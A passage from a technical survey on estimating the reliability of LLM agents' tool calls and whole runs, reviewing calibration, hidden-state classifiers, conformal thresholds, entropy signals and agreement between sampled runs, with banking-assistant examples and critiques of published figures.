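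Most of the improvement over raw confidence comes from recalibration. Kernel regression alone achieves 82% to 93% of MICE's increase in average utility. Subramani and colleagues also tested logistic regression on raw confidence alone, which amounts to Platt scaling. For Llama 3 8B, this gave an average utility of 0.120, compared with 0.125 after adding the similarities. The random forest made better use of the layers than logistic regression did. Drafts from the second half of the network helped more than those from the first half.

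To test MICE on new tools, Subramani and colleagues trained 50 classifiers, each with one tool left out, and tested each on that tool. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the two recalibration methods, which had training calls for every tool. MICE therefore still works on new tools, but loses its advantage over recalibration. The random forest also has negative utility for all three models at a harm of 9. A developer who adds a risky tool should hold its calls for confirmation until some of them have been labeled.

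Calibration can work with relatively few labels. Kernel regression worked best for Llama 3 8B with 150 training calls or fewer, but with 300, the random forest did better than kernel regression trained on all 1,500. A sensible plan is to start with a simple recalibration and consider MICE after collecting a few hundred labels, if the model's internal states are available.

### Other classifiers that read hidden states

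Other researchers have trained classifiers directly on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. Their main results are hard to compare with those of MICE because both the metrics and the outcomes being predicted differ.

| Estimator | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MICE | Drafts from all layers, plus raw confidence | Whether the call exactly matches a reference |
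| Healy and colleagues | Last layer, at the tool name, arguments and end of the call | Whether the call differs from a reference after normalisation |
| Sun and colleagues | All layers, at the last token before the reply | Whether the model would fail without a tool |

Healy and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last layer's states during the call. Although their study's title refers to tool selection, their labels also count wrong arguments as errors. They report accuracies of 73% to 86%. Their detailed results don't support their conclusion that the classifier finds more errors than checking three samples for agreement. In their comparison, the classifier's recall of 0.73 to 0.86 is an average over correct and wrong calls, but the recall for sampling covers only wrong calls. The table gives recall on wrong calls for both methods.

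| Model | Wrong calls found, classifier | Wrong calls found, sampling | Flags that were right, classifier | Flags that were right, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 73% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 45% | 34% | 99% |

The classifier found more errors than the sampling check only for Qwen 7B, where two out of three of its flags were false alarms. The comparison is also shaky. The results for two of the models may include training data, because they cover all 2,411 calls although the design set aside only 20% for testing. For Llama, 43% of the calls in the classifier's results are wrong, while the sampling check's accuracy and recall imply only about 24%, so the two methods apparently weren't scored against the same labels. The classifier's clear advantage is that it needs no extra samples.

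Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report much higher figures, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for six Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. But they predict whether a task needs a tool, which is easier than predicting whether a call is correct. For each model, they labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without tools. They trained a logistic regression on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others.

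The tasks range in difficulty from adding 20 and 20 to multiplying trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so it picks up differences between tasks of similar difficulty as well as between easy and hard ones.

This classifier can't detect a transfer to the wrong Maria, but it runs before the model replies, so it can warn that the model is about to leave out a needed call. Call scores miss that error, so the classifier could run alongside them. Sun and colleagues used it to start each reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." The models then made 38% fewer calls, and their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

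### Conformal guarantees

Recalibrated probabilities are estimates without a guarantee. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits one kind of error, whatever the model or score.

The bound that Malagnino and colleagues give for their system for blocking unwarranted calls is a simple case. The developer scores the model's calls on n requests that really need a tool and sorts the scores from most to least suspicious. To block about a share α of such calls, the developer sets k to αn, rounded down, and uses the score in position k + 1 as the threshold. The system blocks any call with a higher score. For a new request that needs a tool,

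P(the system blocks the call) ≤ (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 200 requests and α = 0.05, k is 10 and the bound is 11/201, or 5.5%. The bound holds if the new request is of the same kind as the others, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 positions in the combined ranking, and the system blocks the call only if that score is in the top 11.

The bound limits how many correct calls are blocked, but not how many wrong calls run. A developer could apply the same argument to labelled wrong calls, but these are scarce. With 20 of them, the strictest rule is to run only calls that look safer than all 20. That rule still lets through up to 1 in 21 wrong calls, and it may hold back most of the correct ones.

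Mouzouni applies conformal calibration to repeated samples. For each of n labelled requests, the system draws ten answers, groups them and ranks the groups from largest to smallest. The developer records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If no sample is acceptable, the rank is one more than the number of groups. The threshold M is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these ranks. For a new request, the system returns the M most common answers, and adds a flag meaning "possibly none of these" if M is larger than the number of groups. With probability at least 1 − α, the result contains an acceptable answer or the flag.

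Suppose a bank labels 99 requests and sets α to 0.1, which makes M the 90th smallest rank. The correct call is the most common one in 85 cases, the second most common in 9 and missing from the samples in 5, so M is 2. For the earlier split of 7, 2 and 1, the system returns the transfers to Maria Lopez and Maria Rossi, and the assistant can ask which one the customer meant. When all ten samples agree, there is only one group, so the system adds the flag to exactly the calls on which the model is most consistent.

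Mouzouni found this in practice with GPT-4.1. On three of five benchmarks, M was 2 and the system flagged 72% to 90% of the answers. On the other two, M was 1, so the system always returned the most common answer and flagged nothing. The guarantee held, since only 2.0% to 4.4% of results had neither an acceptable answer nor a flag, well within the permitted 10%. But if used to decide which calls to run, the method would hold back most calls on some benchmarks and none on others.

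It is more useful for judging a whole system before deployment. Mouzouni's "reliability level" is the number of labelled requests on which the most common answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. It is 85% in the bank's case. In Mouzouni's tests, it ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. These tests covered single questions, maths and code, so they don't measure how often M would exceed 1 for tool calls.

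A score finer than rank might help. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) applies conformal calibration to an adjusted semantic entropy to decide whether a model should answer or abstain, but it does this for general text rather than tool calls.

Both guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the labelled and new requests could be shuffled together without changing their statistical behaviour. Several ordinary events break this:

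- The provider updates the model, so its scores change.
- The developer picks unusually difficult requests for the labelled set.
- Someone who knows the labelled set writes requests to defeat the threshold.
- The system uses ten samples for calibration but stops early in use.

If only the mix of requests has changed, the developer can correct for it by reweighting the labelled requests. After a model update, the developer has to collect new scores.

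Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over requests and possible labelled sets, so coverage for transfers alone may be below 90%. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 labelled requests and a 90% target, there is about an 11% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. A 99% target requires at least 99 labelled requests.

The labels also have to be right, and having a model supply them is risky. When GPT-4.1 judged its own answers without a reference on four of the benchmarks, it approved 77% to 94% of the wrong ones. Comparing each call with a reference call, testing its result or having a person review it is safer.

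### Asking the user

An agent that holds back a call can check with the user instead of refusing. The DidYouMean system, which Subramani and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their approach, rephrases an uncertain request and asks the user to confirm it.

The threshold rule can include this option. Suppose a question costs c, as a fraction of the value of a correct call, and leads to the correct call with probability r. Otherwise nothing runs. Asking is then worth r − c, and it beats running the call when

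p < (h + r − c) / (1 + h)

The table assumes that a question costs a tenth of a correct call and resolves the matter 80% of the time.

| Harm | Run rather than refuse if p is above | Run rather than ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The option of asking makes a large difference for low-risk calls, which are often worth a quick question but almost never worth refusing. If the assistant asks so often that customers get annoyed, c rises and the thresholds fall.

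Leaving the model to decide when to ask a question is unreliable, since Hammer-2.1-7B asked one in only 0.5% of the conversations where a required argument was missing. A score outside the model can trigger the question instead.

The score doesn't show whether the agent should ask the user or look something up. According to *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), only the user can settle a request with several plausible meanings that call for different actions, but if the goal is clear and the agent lacks a fact, it should look the fact up. For example, the agent should ask which Maria the user means if "Send Maria 40 euros" matches three contacts, but check the bank's records if it doubts that Maria's account is still open. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same division by allowing one short question about the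 user's intent and none about data that tools can retrieve.

One way to tell the situations apart is to have the model rate them separately. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent first rates how uncertain the request is, then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. A request gets an uncertainty rating of 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference about a choice it leaves open. Other methods decide what to ask the user. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes SAGE-Agent, which models the uncertainty in each argument of a call, picks the most informative question and penalises redundant ones.

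Tests of clarification can overstate how much asking the user helps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the agent has an `ask_user` tool, and a simulated user replies with exactly the details the researchers removed from the task. The prompt also warns the agent that information may be missing. Real users may misread the question or not know the answer, so a developer should estimate r from real conversations before relying on these thresholds.

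## How entropy changes before and after a tool call

An agent that fixes software or researches a question may make dozens of tool calls in one run, and the serving software can log token entropy at every step. Researchers have tested whether these logs can be used to identify good calls. Some measured how unsure the model was about which tool to use next, while others measured how its entropy changed after it read a tool's result. The findings on that change seem to conflict, probably largely because the studies measured different things.

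### Uncertainty about which tool to use

In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that fixes bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software projects. They defined tool entropy at each step as the entropy of the agent's probabilities over its available tools, given everything it has seen so far. The agent had six tools, for reading, writing and editing files, searching text, finding files and running shell commands, so its tool entropy could range from 0 to ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. When the agent ran on Kimi-K2-Instruct, tool entropy was close to 0 at most steps, such as reading or editing a file, but much higher at a few, for example where several tools could do a similar job.

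Tool entropy doesn't measure uncertainty about the arguments, and neither does agreement across samples on the tool name alone. Tool entropy can also be high when every choice is fine. For example, an even split between the text-search tool and running the same search in the shell gives an entropy of 0.69 nats.

The definition describes the probabilities only as the agent's policy over the tools, without specifying how to estimate them. A developer could score every tool name along a prefix tree, as Cook and Song did with category labels, or sample the step several times and count how often each tool is chosen. The two estimates can differ, so each needs its own threshold. Mao and colleagues credit the idea of tool entropy to ARPO, a training method described below, but ARPO computes entropy over the whole vocabulary at each token.

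At high-entropy steps, their system samples the tool call four times at temperature 1. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model rates the four versions, and the system continues the partial runs with the best combination of rating and log-probability. This produces four, six or eight candidate patches. The system then builds a shared test suite from the debugging steps in all the runs, discards patches that fail too many tests, and has three models vote on the rest.

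Kimi-K2-Instruct solved 72.2% of 500 tasks with eight patches, compared with 63.2% with a single attempt. Part of that gain comes from choosing better among finished patches. The next table isolates the effect of the search by comparing it with independent repeated runs. The last two columns use the same test suite and vote for both methods.

| Model | Patches | Any patch correct, repeated runs | Any patch correct, entropy-guided | Chosen patch correct, repeated runs | Chosen patch correct, entropy-guided |
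|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 4 | 71.8% | 73.8% | 66.6% | 68.4% |
| | 6 | 73.4% | 75.6% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| | 8 | 74.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 72.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4 | 73.4% | 77.4% | 66.4% | 73.8% |
| | 6 | 74.8% | 78.4% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| | 8 | 76.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 74.6% |

The entropy-guided search increased the share of tasks with a correct patch by 2 to 5 percentage points and used 28% fewer tokens on average. The smallest differences are uncertain because the paper reports 70.6% for Kimi with four patches in its main comparison but 68.4% in this breakdown.

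The comparison also can't show that entropy picked the right steps, because no model rated the calls in the repeated runs. A fairer control would resample at random steps and use the same rater. Kang and colleagues ran a control of this kind with a different uncertainty measure, and choosing calls at random lowered accuracy by about three points. The choice of step therefore plausibly matters, but neither result shows how often a high-entropy call is wrong.

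Uncertain steps also tend to cluster. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) examined web-search agents during training and found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool-call turns were consecutive, with up to six in a row. Because the training method took extra samples at such turns, 93.4% of those samples went to one to three runs in a batch. An agent that resamples at every uncertain step could likewise use most of its extra samples on one run.

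### Entropy after the result arrives

ARPO takes its extra samples where entropy rises after a tool result. Dong, Mao and colleagues (*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, 2025) based this on a pilot with two kinds of agent, one using a search engine for knowledge questions and one using a Python interpreter for calculations. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and it rose more after search results than after Python output. They suggest that entropy rises because outside text differs from the model's own reasoning, and that it rises more after a search because search results contain more varied text than the numbers Python returns.

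The pilot did not separate good calls from bad ones, so the rise in entropy can't be taken as a sign of error. A useful search result can also raise entropy by giving the model several ways to continue. ARPO treats the rise as a reason to explore further, and measures it against the first tokens of the run rather than the tokens just before the call.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, did compare good and bad calls. They averaged token entropy over the reasoning before a call, rₖ₋₁, and over the reasoning after its result, rₖ, and took the difference:

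ΔHₖ = H(rₖ) − H(rₖ₋₁)

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both fine-tuned on examples of tool use. The tasks were competition maths, questions that require combining several facts, and harder web-research questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each call as good if its result helped with the problem, and as poor if the call failed, the query was unreasonable or the result was unhelpful. The table shows the average change in entropy, multiplied by 1,000.

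| Model | Calls | Maths | Search | Deep search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Good | −37.3 | −14.5 | −23.1 | −24.9 |
| | Poor | +17.8 | +37.9 | +2.7 | +19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Good | −41.0 | +1.4 | −30.3 | −23.6 |
| | Poor | −1.0 | +33.0 | +2.1 | +11.4 |

Entropy usually fell after good calls and rose after poor ones. Llama had two small exceptions, but in every domain the change was lower after good calls than after poor ones. These averages don't show how well the change identifies a single good call, which would need a measure such as AUROC. When entropy did fall, it fell by similar amounts after both kinds of call. For Qwen, the average fall was 32% after good calls and 28% after poor ones.

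The judge's labels may also be biased. GPT-4o-mini read the model's response to the tool result, and the second entropy value comes from the same text. If the judge tends to approve calls that lead to a confident response, good calls will appear to lower entropy even when the response is wrong.

On the deep-search tasks, the judge rated only 14% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's calls as good (2,122 of 15,124). If entropy fell after 70% of good calls and 50% of poor ones, only about 19% of the calls followed by a fall would be good, so an application that accepted all of them would be accepting mostly poor calls.

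Li and colleagues nevertheless found the signal useful for training. They gave an extra reward for calls that lowered entropy, scaled by how closely the final answer matched the reference, so the model couldn't earn it just by becoming more confident. On five maths and question-answering datasets, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 42.4% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for GRPO, a standard method that rewards whole runs.

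### Similar patterns in correct and failed runs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaDiana* that entropy often fell after a tool result whether the run's final answer was right or wrong, which makes a fall look less reassuring. They measured entropy for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on competition maths, graduate-level science and other expert questions. They compared models running in different harnesses, which are the programs that organise a model's calls, run its tools and manage its history.

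Some long failed runs also had low average entropy, both in the OpenCode harness and when the model answered directly without tools. Repetition might contribute, since a model that repeats itself can predict its next token easily, but it can't be the whole explanation. On the expert questions, a labelling model found repetitive cycles in similar shares of wrong attempts in OpenCode (37%) and another harness, ZeroClaw (39%). Yet on a separate set of questions with images, Gemma's wrong runs in ZeroClaw had higher average entropy than its correct ones.

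How entropy varied with the number of tool calls also depended on the harness. In a third harness, OpenClaw, Gemma's entropy was highest in runs with one tool call and lower in runs with more, and the curves for correct and wrong answers were similar. In OpenCode, the entropy of wrong runs peaked at around four calls, and among runs with six or more calls, correct runs had higher entropy than wrong ones. These curves compare runs with different numbers of calls, so they don't show how entropy changes within a single run.

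A tool result can make a model more confident for bad reasons. Kimi's bug-fixing agent tested its own patch in 440 of 500 runs, but 157 of those runs still failed to produce a correct patch. Mao and colleagues call this self-deceptive debugging. If the agent's tests miss the bug, passing them could lower the agent's entropy just as passing a proper test would.

### Why the findings differ

The choice of labels explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a run makes nine useful calls and then one fatal mistake. If the run is labelled by its final answer, the drops in entropy after the nine useful calls count as drops in a failed run. Zhou and colleagues labelled runs this way, whereas the GPT-4o-mini judge rated each call separately. Entropy could therefore fall mostly after useful calls and still fall often in failed runs.

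The measured change in entropy also depends on how many tokens after the result are counted. Suppose entropy averages 0.30 before a call. After the result, the model writes 30 tokens with an average entropy of 0.60, then 170 tokens with an average of 0.20. Entropy rises by 0.30 over the first 30 tokens, the window used in the ARPO pilot. Li and colleagues' measure would show a fall of 0.04, because the average over all 200 tokens is 0.26.

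The best evidence on timing comes from *ProCredit*, in which Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. They reran each task's acceptance tests after every turn, so they could label turns without a judge. A turn made progress if more tests passed than before, and it was ordinary if the number stayed the same and no tool returned an error. They compared the entropy of the text after each kind of result with the entropy after ordinary turns in the same run. The differences below are in nats, and a dash means the paper states no figure.

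| Model and result | Tokens after the result | Before training | After GRPO | After ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, tool error | 1–20 | +0.235 | +0.129 | +0.245 |
| 4B, progress | 21–60 | – | −0.025 | −0.093 |
| 9B, progress | 21–60 | – | −0.037 | −0.062 |
| 9B, tool error | 61–120 | – | +0.065 | −0.008 |
| 35B, progress | 21–60 | −0.029 | – | −0.080 |
| 35B, tool error | 61–120 | +0.080 | – | +0.017 |

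Errors raised entropy early in the response, while progress lowered it at a somewhat later point. Entropy can therefore rise early and still have a lower average over a longer stretch. The size of both effects depended on training. ProCredit, which rewards each turn for its progress, produced a clearer drop after progress than GRPO did. For the 9B model trained with GRPO, the drop was smaller than its standard deviation across three training runs.

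These labels also miss some good calls, because they identify only calls that changed something for the better. If a user asks the agent to change an alarm, the agent needs to read the list of alarms, but that call passes no new tests and so counts as ordinary.

Training can also change how much entropy falls after a tool call. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the share of calls that lowered entropy, entropy fell by an average of 0.041 after poor calls on deep-search tasks. Before that training, it fell by an average of only 0.025 after good calls, so a threshold chosen on the earlier model would not work on the later one. Thresholds may not carry over between model families either. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) found that Qwen models had higher total entropy than Llama models but were more accurate, although higher entropy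 went with lower accuracy within each family.

Average entropy over reasoning text also mixes uncertainty about decisions with uncertainty about wording. According to *APPO* (2026), a token can have high entropy because several words would do, not because the model is at a turning point in the task. A search result that leads to a long explanation could therefore raise average entropy without making the next action less certain. Entropy can also fall as reasoning progresses, even without a tool call. *ERR+* (2026) found that, in maths reasoning, entropy fell more sharply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Comparing each turn with ordinary turns in the same run, as Ma and colleagues did for ProCredit, helps to separate the effect of a tool result from this general trend.

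Truncating entropy could reverse the direction of a measured change. Zhou and colleagues used truncated entropy, while the other studies of tool results define entropy over the full vocabulary. If a tool result moves the model from two equally likely options to one likely option and a long tail of unlikely ones, full entropy can rise while truncated entropy falls. Truncation could therefore create some of the falls in AlphaDiana. It is less likely to explain why correct and failed runs looked alike, since both were measured the same way.

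The time window and the labels are the most convincing explanations because they allow all the main findings to be true at once. But no experiment has varied them on the same set of runs, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Which signals arrive in time

An application can compute tool entropy and the entropy of the call's own tokens before the call runs, and can use either to hold the call back. It can compute the change in entropy only after the tool has returned a result and the model has started to respond, by which time a call to `send_money` has already sent the money.

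The change in entropy after a call can still inform the next one. Suppose the banking assistant looks up Maria in the customer's contacts, and its entropy stays unusually high while it reasons about the result. The lookup did no harm, and the application can ask the customer to confirm the recipient before the transfer runs. A rise after an error message is less useful, because the application can already read the message. A drop after progress could be more useful, since a tool's reply often doesn't show whether the task has moved forward.

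That drop appeared between the 21st and 60th tokens of the response, and Ma and colleagues analysed only responses of at least 120 tokens. An agent that makes a short call immediately after a tool result may write too little text for the drop to be measured. The developer also needs the token probabilities of the reasoning, which rules out models whose provider hides them.

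## Predicting whether a whole run succeeds

An agent whose calls are each right 95% of the time can still fail many of its tasks, because most tasks take several calls. Suppose a task takes ten calls and a single wrong one ruins it. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives a success rate of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but this is correct only if errors at different calls are independent. With the same accuracy per call, 95% of runs succeed if all the errors fall on the same runs, and only 50% succeed if no run has more than one error, because each call then ruins a different 5% of runs.

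### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues use a two-step agent and a fair coin to prove that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability of success for the whole run. In one case, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. In the other case, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. The same confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

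For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the right answer depends on the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the banking assistant looks up a contact and then sends money, and each step is right 90% of the time. Both are right 81% of the time if ρ is 0, and 85.5% of the time if ρ is 0.5. A positive correlation is likely here, because if the assistant looks up the wrong Maria, it then sends her the money.

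For a run of T steps, one product is always exact:

P(all steps right) = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

Here qₜ is the chance that step t is right given that every earlier step was right. A score for single calls usually estimates pₜ, the chance that step t is right across all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. The gap between them is

qₜ − pₜ = ρₜ √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)) √((1 − Rₜ₋₁) / Rₜ₋₁)

where Rₜ₋₁ is the share of runs with no error before step t, and ρₜ is the correlation between being right at step t and having made no earlier error. With pₜ = 0.95 and ρₜ = 0.1, the gap is 0.007 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 0.033 when only 30% are. A weak correlation therefore matters more late in a long run.

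The argument depends on what counts as a right step. If a step is right only when the run can still succeed after it, the second coin example no longer works, because the run is already lost at step 1. But labeling steps this way requires knowing whether the task is still achievable, which is what the developer wanted to estimate. Real agents also repair some mistakes, so one wrong step doesn't always ruin a run.

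### Dependence and overconfidence in real runs

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 134 games about four times each, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. The simulator includes an expert planner, and a step counted as right if it didn't lengthen the planner's remaining route to the goal. By step 20, the product of the step accuracies was 0.490, but the observed share of runs without a wrong step was 0.622. By step 50, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274.

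Errors therefore clustered in some runs, which made the product too pessimistic. Part of the clustering arose because some games are harder than others. The correlation ρₜ was 0.079 across all runs but 0.035 among repeats of the same game. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation among repeats was 0.021, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Stricter definitions of a right step gave clearly positive correlations for both models, from 0.18 to 0.40.

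Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product too high. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions, the calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the product of the confidences. In the one condition with correlated errors, overconfidence distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did. A developer can't know in advance which effect will be larger.

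An alternative is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts were on average 12 percentage points too low during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten. Llama's were 30 points too high early on and 83 points too high at the end. Most runs still going near the step limit fail, and the forecasts didn't drop enough to reflect this. An average over all steps can hide the problem when early and late errors partly cancel, as Qwen's do.

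The next table compares these forecasts with a much simpler score, the number of steps taken so far. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The figures are AUROCs, with every step of every run counted as one forecast.

| Model and task | Stated chance of success | Product of stated step confidences | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
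| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Step count is a weak predictor of success on HotpotQA, where most runs take exactly three steps. On ALFWorld, it predicts success better than any of the agent's self-assessments, and Llama's forecasts are worse than guessing. Developers should therefore check that a score for whole runs predicts success better than step count before relying on it.

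The mistakes also came early. In ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, the first one came 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In about 60% of these runs, the remaining route later returned to its length before the mistake, but at most 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agent used to undo its mistakes. Harder games could also explain part of it, since they could cause both more errors and more failures.

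### The test by Bouchard and Chauhan

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the uncertainty of a run as a sum over the initial request, every action by the agent, and every reply from a tool or user. The paper's pilot used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on two of τ²-bench's customer-service domains. It scored only the agent's actions and averaged the scores over the run. Mean NLL, token entropy and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

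Bouchard and Chauhan ran a much broader comparison, with five models on the multi-turn part of BFCL and on three τ²-bench domains. In τ²-bench, GPT-4.1-mini simulated the customer. For each task they recorded one greedy run and three more at temperature 0.7, then tested how well each score predicted whether the greedy run succeeded. The table shows how often the greedy runs succeeded.

| Task set | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniMax-M3 |
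|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn | 200 | 54% | 5% | 26% | 65% | 49% |
| Airline | 50 | 24% | 52% | 20% | 74% | 74% |
| Telecom | 114 | 11% | 25% | 11% | 80% | 61% |
| Retail | 114 | 37% | 45% | 16% | 68% | 55% |

Some of these models are weak by current standards. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) left telecom out of a similar test because modern agents' scores had levelled off near the top. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96.5% of the telecom tasks in the pilot.

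The samples are also small. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and task set, fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome. The 95% confidence interval for an AUROC is typically ±0.17 in those eight and ±0.10 in the other twelve, so patterns across many combinations are more reliable than any single AUROC.

### Combining token probabilities across turns

For each turn, Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the tokens of the action, which is either a tool call or a message to the user. They used the probability of the whole text, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a confidence based on the entropy of the top five tokens. They then combined the turns by taking the first turn's score, the mean, the minimum or the last turn's score. These rules can rank the same two runs differently, as in this invented example:

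| Run | Confidence at each turn | First | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Run A looks safer by every rule except the minimum, which depends entirely on its doubtful third turn.

No rule worked everywhere. Three scores, four rules and 20 combinations of model and task set give 240 AUROCs, of which 91 were below 0.5. Most of these 91 could be due to chance, but 21 had confidence intervals entirely below 0.5, mainly on telecom, so higher confidence was evidence of failure in those cases. The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

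| Score and model | Task set | First | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability, Qwen3.5-9B | Telecom | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Geometric mean, GPT-4o-mini | Telecom | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean, GPT-4o-mini | Retail | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean, MiniMax-M3 | Airline | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Geometric mean, Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

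The best AUROC for token probabilities on τ²-bench is 0.725, obtained with the mean (first row). Using the first turn instead lowers it to 0.228. For GPT-4o-mini, the minimum is the best of the four rules on retail and the worst on telecom, so a developer who chose a rule based on one domain could hold back the wrong runs on the other.

One possible cause is that failing agents often repeat themselves. *TRACER* (2026), a proposal for scoring whole runs, notes that token confidence can stay high while an agent loops or misuses its tools. Many confident, repetitive turns would raise the mean for a failed run. On airline, where the mean did worst, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all five models. MiniMax-M3's failed runs averaged 19.2 turns, and its successful runs averaged 11.7. The number of turns alone had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.78 there, higher than any of the twelve token-probability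 scores. But the final number of turns is known only after the run, so it can't be used to predict failure earlier.

### Agreement between whole runs

Repeated sampling needs a rule for deciding whether two runs agree. Suppose the banking assistant's greedy run asks the customer a question, checks the balance, sends 40 euros to Maria Lopez and reports, "Done, Maria has her money." One rerun sends the same payment but checks the balance afterwards. Another skips the balance check and pays Maria Rossi. Both end with the same message. The five main rules score the reruns as follows:

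| Agreement on | Calculation | Same payment, other order | Wrong Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 if both runs start with the same type of action | 1 | 1 |
| Set of tools | Action types in both runs ÷ action types in either | 1 | 0.67 |
| Order of tools | 1 − edits needed to match the sequences ÷ longer length | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Final message | 1 − probability that the messages contradict each other | near 1 | near 1 |
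| Judged outcome | 1 if an LLM judge finds the same result | 1 | 0 |

The score is the average over the three reruns. A message to the user counts as an action type. The tool-based rules ignore arguments, so order agreement gives a higher score to the rerun that paid the wrong person. The judge reads both transcripts in full and decides whether they reached the same outcome, without knowing whether either was correct.

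On BFCL, agreement on actions or on the outcome reached AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which succeeded on only ten tasks. Its AUROC was 0.71 for agreement on the first action and 0.29 for agreement on order. On τ²-bench, AUROCs for first-action agreement were mostly near chance, because agents nearly always begin with a message to the customer.

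Agreement on the judged outcome and agreement on the set of tools were most often the best predictors of success. On airline, the judged outcome scored 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the set of tools scored 0.819 for GPT-OSS-20B. On telecom, the set of tools scored 0.85 for MiniMax-M3. Agreement on the final message scored from 0.832 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline down to chance or below for several models on telecom. The final message gives only the agent's account of what it did, and two runs can report the same success after doing different things.

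Even these results look weaker when compared with predictions from the number of turns alone. On the airline tasks, the turn count had a higher AUROC than the best agreement score for three of the five models: GPT-4o-mini (0.67 against 0.65), Qwen2.5-7B (0.70 against 0.58) and MiniMax-M3 (0.78 against 0.74). Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether agreement adds information once the number of turns is known.

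### When failed runs agree

The judged outcome had an AUROC of 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom, where the model succeeded on 11% of tasks. When most runs fail, the judge mostly compares failed runs with each other. Across τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where one succeeded and the other failed.

A simplified calculation shows how this reverses the score. Assume that each rerun succeeds 11% of the time, whatever happened in the greedy run. The expected agreement is then

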